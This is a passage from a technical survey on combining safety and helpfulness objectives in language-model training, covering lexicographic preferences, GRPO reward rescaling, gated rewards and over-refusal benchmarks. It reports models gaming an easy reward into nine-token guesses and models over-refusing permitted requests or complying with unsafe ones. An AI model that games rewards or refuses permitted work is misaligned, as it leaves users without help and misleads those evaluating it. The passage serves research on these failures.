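Some designers don't want any gain elsewhere to make up for a loss of safety. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out which assumptions about preferences lead to this position. They start from standard expected utility theory, which has four axioms. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity requires that the comparisons don't go in circles. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one is better. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some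 mixture of A and C is as good as B.

These axioms together imply a single utility number. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity the utility becomes a list of numbers, which a person compares in order of priority. Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which makes any chance of a certain unsafe outcome, however small, worse than every lottery over safe outcomes. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the list has exactly two numbers:

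safe outcome: (0, its ordinary utility)

unsafe outcome: (−1, 0)

The average of the first number is minus the probability of an unsafe outcome, so the agent picks the policy with the lowest such probability and uses ordinary utility only to break ties. In one example, an agent gives up a large reward because reaching it would add a 10% risk of an unsafe outcome. From another starting point, where both routes are equally risky, it goes for the reward.

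To extend this to tasks with many steps, they assume that past events don't change preferences about the future. They then prove that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal from every starting point.

Constrained processes lack this property. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 10 and a cost of 1, a refusal has 0 for both, and the limit on the average cost is 0.3. The best policy gives the full answer to 30% of identical requests, chosen at random, and refuses the rest. Constraints can require this randomness because they violate independence as well as continuity. In the earlier example, the coin toss between two policies ranked above both of them.

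Shakerinava and colleagues also compare a penalty, a constraint and a strict priority for an agent crossing an area that contains a dangerous region. The agent goes all the way around the region under the strict priority or a constraint that allows no risk, but cuts through part of it to save distance under a penalty or a looser constraint.

Strict priority can make a language model give up a lot of usefulness for a small gain in safety. Among the four responses to the dual-use request, the bare refusal has the highest safety score, 1.0, so it ranks first even though the partial answer scores 0.95 and is far more useful. Safety estimates are rarely exactly equal, so a tiny difference, perhaps only noise, would decide nearly every choice. Shakerinava and colleagues say that a priority is appropriate only when the objectives can't be traded off, and that this may be uncommon.

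A thresholded lexicographic method softens the rule by treating all safety scores above some level as equal. If the level is 0.9, the refusal and the partial answer tie on safety, and the partial answer wins on helpfulness. The borderline answer, with a safety score of 0.6, still loses to both.

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, replaces the threshold with a curve, partly because a designer may not know where to put the threshold. One of its rules subtracts the square of the safety penalty from the performance total. In one test, an agent can reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving two doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by going around. Each open door incurs a penalty of 10. If each move subtracts 1 point, leaving one door open takes 7 moves and scores −7 − 100 = −107, while closing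 both scores −8, so the agent closes both. A penalty of 0.5 would subtract only 0.25, so the agent can still accept small violations for a large enough gain. In the paper's experiments, agents using a different curve, with a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses, learned faster than agents using the thresholded method.

They applied these curves to the expected total for each action, so the order of averaging matters here too. In another of their tests, an agent may drop a bottle, with a penalty of 50 for leaving it behind. A 10% chance of that penalty has an expected value of −5, and squaring the expected value subtracts 25, the same as for a certain penalty of 5. Squaring each outcome before averaging would subtract 250 for the risky action and still only 25 for the certain one. A designer who worries about rare, severe accidents should therefore apply the curve to each outcome.

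## Training against the combined reward

A reward that ranks every response correctly can still train a model to do the wrong thing, because training programs rarely use the scores unchanged. Many compare a few responses to the same prompt and rescale the differences between their scores, which can remove the effect of the weights the designer chose.

### How GRPO rescales a reward

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and the program converts each reward into an advantage:

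advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

Suppose a reward for maths problems gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a short one. The model writes four responses, all wrong, and one of them is short. The rewards are (0.1, 0, 0, 0), with an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433, so the short answer has an advantage of 0.075/0.0433, or about 1.73. If the rewards were (1, 0, 0, 0), the average and standard deviation would also be ten times as large, so the advantage would still be 1.73.

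The designer chose a weight of 0.1 to make brevity a minor concern, but in this group the weight has no effect. It matters only if the group also contains a correct answer:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 0.9 | 1.72 |
| Wrong and short | 0.1 | -0.40 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | -0.66 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | -0.66 |

If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. In those groups, training reinforces any short answer at full strength. Short answers then become more common, and correct answers become rarer if they usually need some working.

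The same rescaling affects the four responses to the dual-use request. The product of helpfulness and safety was 0.10 for both the harmful answer and the refusal, 0.57 for the partial answer and 0.48 for the borderline answer. Rescaling gives the first two an advantage of −0.99, the partial answer 1.20 and the borderline answer 0.78, so training makes both the partial and borderline answers more likely. If the model had written a second refusal instead of the partial answer, the borderline answer's advantage would have been 1.73.

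### When the easy score takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) analyses this problem with a small model of two rewards, each 0 or 1. One is hard to earn, such as correctness, and the other is easy, such as brevity. The policy chooses among three kinds of response: a blank, which earns nothing; a shortcut, which always earns the easy reward; and an attempt, which aims for the hard one.

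Two numbers describe the task. With probability η, a shortcut or an attempt earns both rewards. Otherwise, a shortcut earns only the easy reward, and an attempt earns only the hard reward with probability ρ or else nothing. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9:

| Response | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
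| Attempt | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

GRPO provably ends up choosing the shortcut every time, whatever policy it starts from, as long as η and ρ are both below 1. The theorem covers any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for two successes than for one. It describes average updates over unlimited training. In one example, the policy starts with 45% attempts and 5% shortcuts. Attempts become more common at first, and then shortcuts take over.

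Part of the fault lies in the formula. The sum gives the shortcut 1.10 and the attempt 1.01, so a designer who cares more about correctness has written the wrong reward. Lowering the weight on brevity fixes the formula but may not fix the training. If no response can earn both rewards, an attempt has the higher expected reward whenever the weight on brevity, relative to correctness, is below ρ. Li, Woo and colleagues calculated how low that relative weight has to be for GRPO with groups of eight:

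| Chance that an attempt succeeds (ρ) | Limit from expected reward | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The last row shows that training can fail even when the formula is correct. With a relative weight of 0.1, an attempt is worth 0.3 on average and a shortcut 0.1. But when training started with 60% shortcuts, GRPO selected the shortcut at every weight tested, down to 0.001. The same weight also has to work for both easy and hard prompts, and the hard ones limit how large it can be.

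Their remedy is a gate. With P for the hard reward and A for the easy one,

R = P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

When λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The mixed second difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 0.5, so the reward represents the condition that brevity counts only for correct answers. A short wrong answer now has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Training then provably settles on attempting the task from any starting policy, provided attempts sometimes succeed.

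The full method, trust-anchored gating, also selects which reward should act as the gate. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy's writing has shifted from the original model's. The reward that causes the smallest shift becomes the gate, because a large shift suggests that the model has found a way to exploit the reward. In tests, the easy rewards shifted the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. The method assumes that at least one of the rewards can't be exploited this way. A designer who already knows which objective comes first can skip the selection step.

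### Brevity, speed and correctness in practice

For the main brevity test, Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on hard maths problems. The easy reward was 1 for any response under 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The measure pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts at a problem is correct:

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share both correct and short |
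|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum weighted 0.9/0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

The models trained on either sum or on the minimum learned to write a bare guess in nine tokens. The gated model kept most of the accuracy of the model trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter.

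The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which, like the product, gives no reward for a short wrong answer. The model trained on the minimum met both conditions 20.5% of the time. The gated model met them 33.2% of the time and would have scored higher under the minimum, so the minimum failed because training did not maximize it. A likely reason is that the minimum gives no reward for a correct answer of 201 tokens. Only 0.3% of responses were both correct and short before training, and the easiest way to produce more was to guess. The gate gives half credit for a long correct answer, so the model can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

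In a second test, the easy reward was 1 for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040, so a weight that is safe for one model can be too high for another.

The log-sigmoid sum also collapsed. When each score is 0 or 1, each transformed term takes only two values, so the total is a rescaled plain sum, and GRPO removes the rescaling. The log-sigmoid sum can improve on the plain sum only when scores take more than two values.

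For programming, the easy reward was 1 for code that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.350 with the sum, 0.595 with the gate and 0.593 with correctness alone.

The brevity test was unusually favourable to shortcuts. Responses were limited to 512 tokens and the untrained model averaged 497, so the limit probably cut off many responses before the final answer. Starting with a stronger model helped only in some cases. Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of its problems before training. It ended between 55% and 62% with the plain sum, close to the 63% it reached with the gate, while training on correctness alone brought it to 77%. Llama-3.2-3B started at 50%, but under the sum it gave bare guesses and got less than 30% right. A strong start didn't protect either model when the added reward was for negative answers, which almost never coincided with the correctness reward. Both models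 ended below 7% under that sum.

The proofs cover only two rewards, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the method assumes a single primary objective. The easy rewards in the experiments were artificial ones that the researchers added.

### When one of the scores is safety

None of these experiments used a safety score. The arithmetic of GRPO still applies, because it depends only on the values of the scores. The theorem is harder to apply, because which score is easier to earn can change from prompt to prompt. A bare refusal earns the full safety score on almost any prompt, so refusing is usually the easiest way to earn reward. For a model trained only to be helpful, though, fully answering a dangerous question may be easier.

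*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that read both images and text, using a weighted sum that includes a reward for safety and a penalty for refusing harmless requests. In early experiments with nearly equal weights on the two, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger. The results above suggest checking such a weight again for each new model.

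A safety gate would normally give credit for helpfulness only if the response is safe. This makes safety, the easy score, the gate, which is the reverse of the second proof. With λ = 1, a harmful answer earns 0, a refusal 0.5 and a safe, helpful answer 1. Suppose the model writes three harmful answers and one refusal. The refusal has an advantage of 1.73, and favoring it is right if the request has no safe answer. But if a safe partial answer exists and the model hasn't found it yet, training makes the model more likely to refuse and less likely to find that answer later. The plain product avoids this by giving an unhelpful refusal 0, but then all four responses score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

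### Standardising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds the rewards before rescaling them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardises each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts.

Standardising each reward separately keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards, and the second response earns one reward while the first earns none, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second response earns both rewards and the first earns none, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both groups. Standardising separately gives −1 and 1 in the first group but −2 and 2 in the second, before the batch is rescaled. A weight of 0.1 also keeps its effect, because the program applies it after standardising.

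Another way to keep the weights is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The short wrong answer from the first example would then have an advantage of 0.075, compared with 0.75 for a response with a reward of 1. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where the model had to call software tools in a required format. None of the resulting model's output had the correct format, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

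They then compared two ways of making accuracy matter more than length. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on maths problems, with a length reward of 1 for responses of up to 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many responses ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The alternative was a conditioned reward, which gives credit for length only if the answer is correct. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the results with equal weights were:

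| Length reward | Training method | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With equal weights, a correctness reward plus a conditioned length reward gives 0, 0, 1 and 2 in the four cases. That is twice the gated reward with λ = 1, and the factor of two makes no difference under GRPO. The fourth row is therefore a different team's test of the same gate. Accuracy was again higher than with the unconditional reward, but the model exceeded the limit more often. The accuracy gains are uncertain because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is fewer than two problems. On the other four maths tests, conditioning changed GDPO's accuracy by between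 −0.4 and +1.9 points.

Standardising each reward separately is not enough to prevent a collapse. In the brevity test by Li, Woo and colleagues, MO-GRPO, which is similar to GDPO, ended with a pass@4 of 0.217, about the same as the plain sum. MO-GRPO skips GDPO's final rescaling, but that step multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so it probably would not have prevented the collapse, although nobody tested GDPO itself on this task.

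The difference between the studies may come from how often one response could earn both rewards. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 74% of the model's answers on one of the easier tests were within the length limit before training. In the brevity test, 0.3% of answers were both correct and short. The two-reward model behaves similarly. With ρ = 0.9 and the same starting policy, MO-GRPO selected the shortcut at η = 0.1 and kept the attempt at η = 0.2.

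### When multiplying is the same as gating

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, control length by multiplying the whole reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer:

R′ = R · S, where S = 1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

If R is 0 or 1, multiplying it by S is exactly a gate. A wrong answer receives 0 whatever its length, and a correct one receives S. The product differs from a gate when R can take values in between. With α = 0.33, cutting a response from the average length to half of it raises S from 0.75 to 0.86. This adds 0.11 to the reward when R = 1 but only 0.03 when R = 0.3, so the incentive to be brief grows smoothly with quality.

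A threshold gate applies the length penalty only if R is above some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 and the same α, an average-length response with R = 0.49 keeps 0.49, while one with R = 0.51 drops to 0.51 − 0.25 = 0.26, so the better response earns less. In chat experiments, every cut-off the researchers tried led to lower rewards than ordinary GRPO and to overly short responses, whereas multiplication kept the rewards up. The researchers attribute this to the jump at the threshold, but their main chat runs used an α of only 0.00133, which would make the jump tiny, so this may not be the whole explanation.

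They also show why adding a length score is riskier. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is the reward minus its group average:

Adding: (R − average R) + λ(S − average S)

Multiplying: R · (S − average S) + average S · (R − average R) − covariance of R and S

In the first line, length affects the reward equally for good and bad responses, whereas in the second, R scales its effect. With the multiplicative reward, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on a chat test, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, it scored 90.6 and averaged 2,343 tokens.

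As with other products, a negative R would reverse the effect and favour longer responses. For chat, they applied a logistic function to the gap between a response's score and a reference response's score. They did this to stabilise training, but it also keeps R above zero.

The rescaling problem remains when every response succeeds, even with gates or multiplication. If a group contains three correct answers of 500 tokens and one of 520, their rewards differ only slightly, but the longer answer has an advantage of −1.73. Li, Lou and colleagues leave out groups in which every response has the top score. They also choose the largest α at which a top-scoring response of average length almost never has a negative advantage.

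### When no response passes the gate

In a group with no correct answer, a weighted sum can teach the model the wrong thing, while a gate teaches it nothing. All the rewards are 0, so all the advantages are too. For a score of 0 or 1, *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G responses contains both successes and failures:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

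where p is the chance that a single response succeeds. For groups of eight:

| Chance that a response passes | Groups with something to learn from |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

Each extra condition in a gate lowers p, the probability that a response passes. If a response passes each of five veto criteria half the time, independently, it passes all five about 3% of the time, and only 22% of groups of eight responses contain a success.

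How often this happens depends on the task. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 74% of groups carried no signal when a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to program. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), every response earned 0 in 18% of groups of eight. Such groups may also do harm. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model still applies when the advantages vanish, so a model can drift or even unlearn on the hardest prompts.

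One remedy is a soft gate, which opens gradually. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a model with four billion parameters to answer questions by searching. After progress stalled with a reward for correctness alone, Verma switched to a sum of five terms, for correctness, use of evidence, economy, varied searches and valid commands. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then changed the reward to

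reward = F + F · σ(F) · (the other four terms)

where F measures, from 0 to 1, how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. The multiplier F · σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at F = 0.1, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 at F = 1. This helped, but a later run without the gate also avoided collapse and merely did worse, so the gate can't take all the credit.

A soft gate works only if the score it depends on can take partial values. If F is 0 for every response, the group still has no signal, as Verma notes. The formula also gates the penalties, so a wrong answer after thirty pointless searches gets the same reward as a wrong answer after one. That may be tolerable for wasted searches, but a safety penalty should stay outside the gate, because an action can do harm even when the task fails.

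Scores finer than 0/1 have helped in safety training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained two chat models with a safety judge and found that 0/1 rewards left most groups of eight responses without a training signal. It recommends using the judge's probability as the reward for harmful prompts and adding a helpfulness term for benign ones. In one variant, responses that a second model labelled harmful earned 0. This increased refusals on a test of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts without clearly improving safety.

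GRPO magnifies small errors in fine-grained scores. If four responses are equally safe and the judge scores them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, the last has an advantage of 1.73. A developer can reduce this problem by skipping groups whose scores differ by no more than the judge's usual error.

Scoring each step of a solution also gives more signal, but it can take a lot of compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a method that judges each step by having the model finish the solution from that step several times. These extra attempts made up 91% of the generated text. The method was ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates, but finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both could generate the same amount of text. *VeriGate* uses step scores only for groups where the final answers provide no signal.

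Adjusting the advantages takes less compute but can't help when they are all zero. *HPO* (2026) reduces the weight of negative advantages, which far outnumber positive ones when success is rare. This changes how training uses a rare success, but it only helps if the group contains one.

Better starting policies address the cause by raising p. Developers can first train the model on worked examples, as OpenAI did before reinforcement learning in safe-completion training. They can also start with easier prompts or add hints to hard ones. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* used hints on about 4,500 problems that the model almost never solved. Training on those problems without hints made the model worse over time because it overfitted to the few it could solve.

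A developer who trains in stages should start with the hard score and add the easy one later. One baseline in the brevity test used a Lagrange multiplier to reward short answers until at least half were short. The multiplier then fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the program trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run, but the model still ended with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222.

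### Choosing a rule

Before training, a designer can have the starting model answer a few hundred prompts several times each, then count how often the responses pass each test and how often they pass both. If the more important score is also the harder one, credit for the easier score should depend on the harder one. The gate with partial credit is a better default than the minimum or the product because a response that meets only the main objective still earns some reward. At a pass rate of 5% or more, at least a third of groups of eight responses will usually provide a training signal. At around 1%, the model probably needs examples, hints or partial credit first.

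If both scores are about equally easy to improve and often improve together, a weighted sum may be enough, and standardising the scores separately helps preserve the weights. A short trial can check this by halving a weight. If nothing changes, as happened with length, that weight isn't controlling the trade-off.

A hard gate does little harm to training when nearly every response passes it. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, multiplies a judge's score by 0 if the response is garbled or badly formatted and by 1 otherwise. A safety gate also does little harm on harmless prompts, where most answers pass. On dangerous prompts, the designer should also measure how often the model produces a safe answer that isn't a refusal, because a model that never produces one can only learn to refuse.

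The rarer success is, the more accurate the gate has to be. Suppose 1% of responses actually succeed and the scorer wrongly passes 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 pass correctly and 198 pass by mistake, so about two-thirds of the responses that get credit are failures. Multiplying by a finer score won't fix a scorer like this, since GRPO would still magnify its mistakes. The developer needs a better scorer, or a starting model that succeeds more often.

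## Testing whether the trained model follows the condition

The tester can also check whether the trained model follows the condition by computing the mixed second difference with four measured rates of behaviour in place of the four rewards.

### A two-by-two test of behaviour

Suppose a language model may give detailed answers except on dangerous subjects. The tester writes prompts in sets of four. Two ask for an overview and two ask for details, and each pair has one harmless subject and one dangerous one. Everything else, such as the length and the stated reason for asking, stays the same. The tester then counts how often the model refuses or leaves out something the prompt asked for. The model should do this only when the prompt asks for details on a dangerous subject.

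These are invented results for three models:

| Share of requests withheld | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview, harmless subject | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Details, harmless subject | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Overview, dangerous subject | 4% | 90% | 2% |
| Details, dangerous subject | 92% | 92% | 4% |
| Mixed second difference, in points | 86 | 0 | 1 |
| Average share handled correctly | 96% | 75% | 75% |

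For the first model, the difference is 92 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 86 points, so it follows the condition. The second model avoids dangerous subjects altogether, withholding even harmless overviews, while the third answers nearly everything, including requests for dangerous details. The second and third models have the same average score, but the second over-restricts and the third under-enforces, which are the two errors of the additive fit.

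The first two models differ only on requests for overviews. A test made up entirely of dangerous requests for details would score both at 92%. Adding the harmless requests for details would not distinguish them, because the gap between harmless and dangerous subjects is 89 points for both.

The tester should still report all four rates. A model with withholding rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 96% also has a difference of 86 points, but it turns down one in ten permitted requests. Reducing the number of independent prompts per cell from 200 to 20 raises the standard error of the first model's difference from about 2.7 points to about 8.7.

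Some conditions concern the user instead of the subject. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that model to apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk and to users who may be under 18. For rules like these, the tester can use the same prompt and change only the flag or the age signal. Half of the prompts should be about things the rule doesn't restrict, such as homework, to check that the model doesn't become more cautious about everything.

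### Public tests with safe and unsafe prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first dedicated test of over-refusal, which means declining a request that the rules allow. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits to the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

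Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, the figures were 14% and 16%. A small model from Mistral fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with very unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting to particular words.

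Tests of this kind have become easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts from ten public collections through six models in August 2026 and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports rates close to zero on its own benign prompts, which cover sensitive subjects in seven languages:

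| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests: no system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt | Refusals of benign requests: no system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

With the system prompt, all three models gave harmful responses less often and refused benign requests more often. The rate of harmful responses also depends on how strict the grader is. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively by design and flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

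Models still make mistakes on prompts closer to the boundary. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models from the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of benign boundary questions. Across all the models tested, safer models refused more benign questions, with a correlation of 0.84.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such pattern among 21 open-weight models, where the correlation between refusing benign prompts and complying with harmful ones was −0.03. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of toxic ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the relationship may depend on which models a study includes. A tester can't infer one error rate from the other and has to measure both.

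Fine-tuning can reduce a model's refusals of unsafe prompts as well as safe ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B, trained to refuse in a psychologically informed way, that refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. It also refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59% for the original model. Testing only the safe prompts would have missed this drop and made the fine-tuned version look successful.

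Some benchmarks combine the two rates into one number, like the F1 score for Rule-Based Rewards. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) pairs each unsafe question with a minimally edited safe one, such as a question about evading taxes with one about reducing them legally. It reports the refusal rate on the unsafe questions, the answer rate on the safe ones, and the harmonic mean of the two rates. A model that refuses every unsafe question but answers only 20% of the safe ones has a harmonic mean of 33%, compared with a plain average of 60%.

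Matched prompts also show why the overall refusal rate is misleading. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The three tasks in a set ask for the same kind of work, but the target is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They scored 19 models by Youden's J:

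J = refusal rate on the riskiest targets − refusal rate on the human proteins

Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts. The three groups of prompts are the same size, so Kimi K2.6 must have refused at least 83% of the tasks about human proteins, and its J can't be above 0.17.

J compares only two cells of the two-by-two table, so it can't distinguish a model that declines risky design work from one that avoids pathogens altogether. Five of the 47 sets partly address this because they are ordinary scripting tasks that a well-calibrated model should do regardless of the target.

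The riskiest tasks in the main set have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't always right. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote another 15 prompts with clearly harmful aims, and three models refused these only about 1% of the time. Counting refusals also misses partial help. Half of the 18 frontier models tended to answer the riskiest tasks with caveats and omissions.

Longer interactions need the same two measurements. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds multi-turn scenarios to a set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, uses one judge to identify unsafe actions and another to separate justified refusals from unnecessary ones.

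### When the condition detector makes mistakes

A conditional rule often relies on a detector, such as a classifier that labels each prompt as hazardous or permitted. Suppose 2% of prompts are hazardous, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, it flags 180 of the 200 hazardous ones and 490 of the 9,800 permitted ones. Only 180 of the 670 flagged prompts, or about 27%, are hazardous.

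If these flags decide which training prompts carry the penalty, 73% of the penalized prompts are permitted requests. Here is how much better detectors would do:

| Hazardous prompts caught | Permitted prompts flagged | Flagged prompts per 10,000 | Share of flagged prompts that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 670 | 27% |
| 100% | 5% | 690 | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 278 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 200 | 90% |

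Catching every hazardous prompt barely raises the share of flags that are correct, while reducing false alarms raises it a lot. A balanced test set hides this problem, because 95% of the original detector's flags would be correct if half of the test prompts were hazardous. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since the detector classifies about 95% of the 10,000 prompts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would get about 98% right.

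Whether 27% is acceptable depends on the stakes. With the home robot's numbers, a detailed answer is worth 2 on a permitted prompt and −4 on a hazardous one. The model should answer only if the probability that the prompt is hazardous is below one third, the robot's break-even point.

Answering all 670 flagged prompts would earn an average reward of (490 × 2 − 180 × 4)/670 = 0.39, so the model would score higher by ignoring this detector. If the penalty for a hazardous answer were 100 instead of 4, the threshold for withholding would drop to about 2%, and the model would be right to withhold on every flagged prompt.

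A graded penalty makes better use of a detector that outputs a probability p that a prompt is hazardous. Instead of subtracting 6 for details on every flagged prompt, the designer subtracts 6p. Suppose p is 80% for 150 of the flagged prompts and about 11.5% for the other 520. Details are then worth 2 − 4.8 = −2.8 in the first group and 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 in the second, so the best policy withholds them only in the first. Compared with the fixed penalty, this policy turns down 30 permitted requests instead of 490, but it answers 80 hazardous ones instead of 20.

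The detector's probabilities have to match the real mix of prompts. A detector calibrated on the balanced test set would give 95% where the true figure is 27%. GRPO also removes part of the benefit of a graded penalty. All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so they share the same p. If every response either gives the details or doesn't, rescaling leaves only the sign of the reward difference between the two kinds of response, and the graded penalty acts as a threshold at one third. To encourage safe partial answers, the reward also has to grade how dangerous each response is.

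Anthropic made these choices in the deployed classifiers for Fable 5.1, which allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but block them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be looking. The kind of file is easier to observe than the user's intent, so Anthropic accepts that the rule will block some innocent work. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

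False alarms were easy to notice with Fable 5, which handed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review, defends giving priority to preventing missed attacks but argues that a trigger rate of about 5% should fall to 1% and then 0.1%, since most requests aren't malicious. If one request in a thousand were malicious and 5% of requests set off the trigger, at most 2% of the triggers could be correct.

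The tester should measure the model with and without such classifiers. Fable 5.1's 0% refusal rate on benign requests comes from a test without them, so it doesn't include their false alarms.

### When irrelevant wording changes the answer

A model can also respond to details that should make no difference. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 120 harmful aims in four ways, with wording that was either abstract or more specific and that either named the risk or didn't. The aim stayed the same, so a model that follows the condition should treat all four versions alike.

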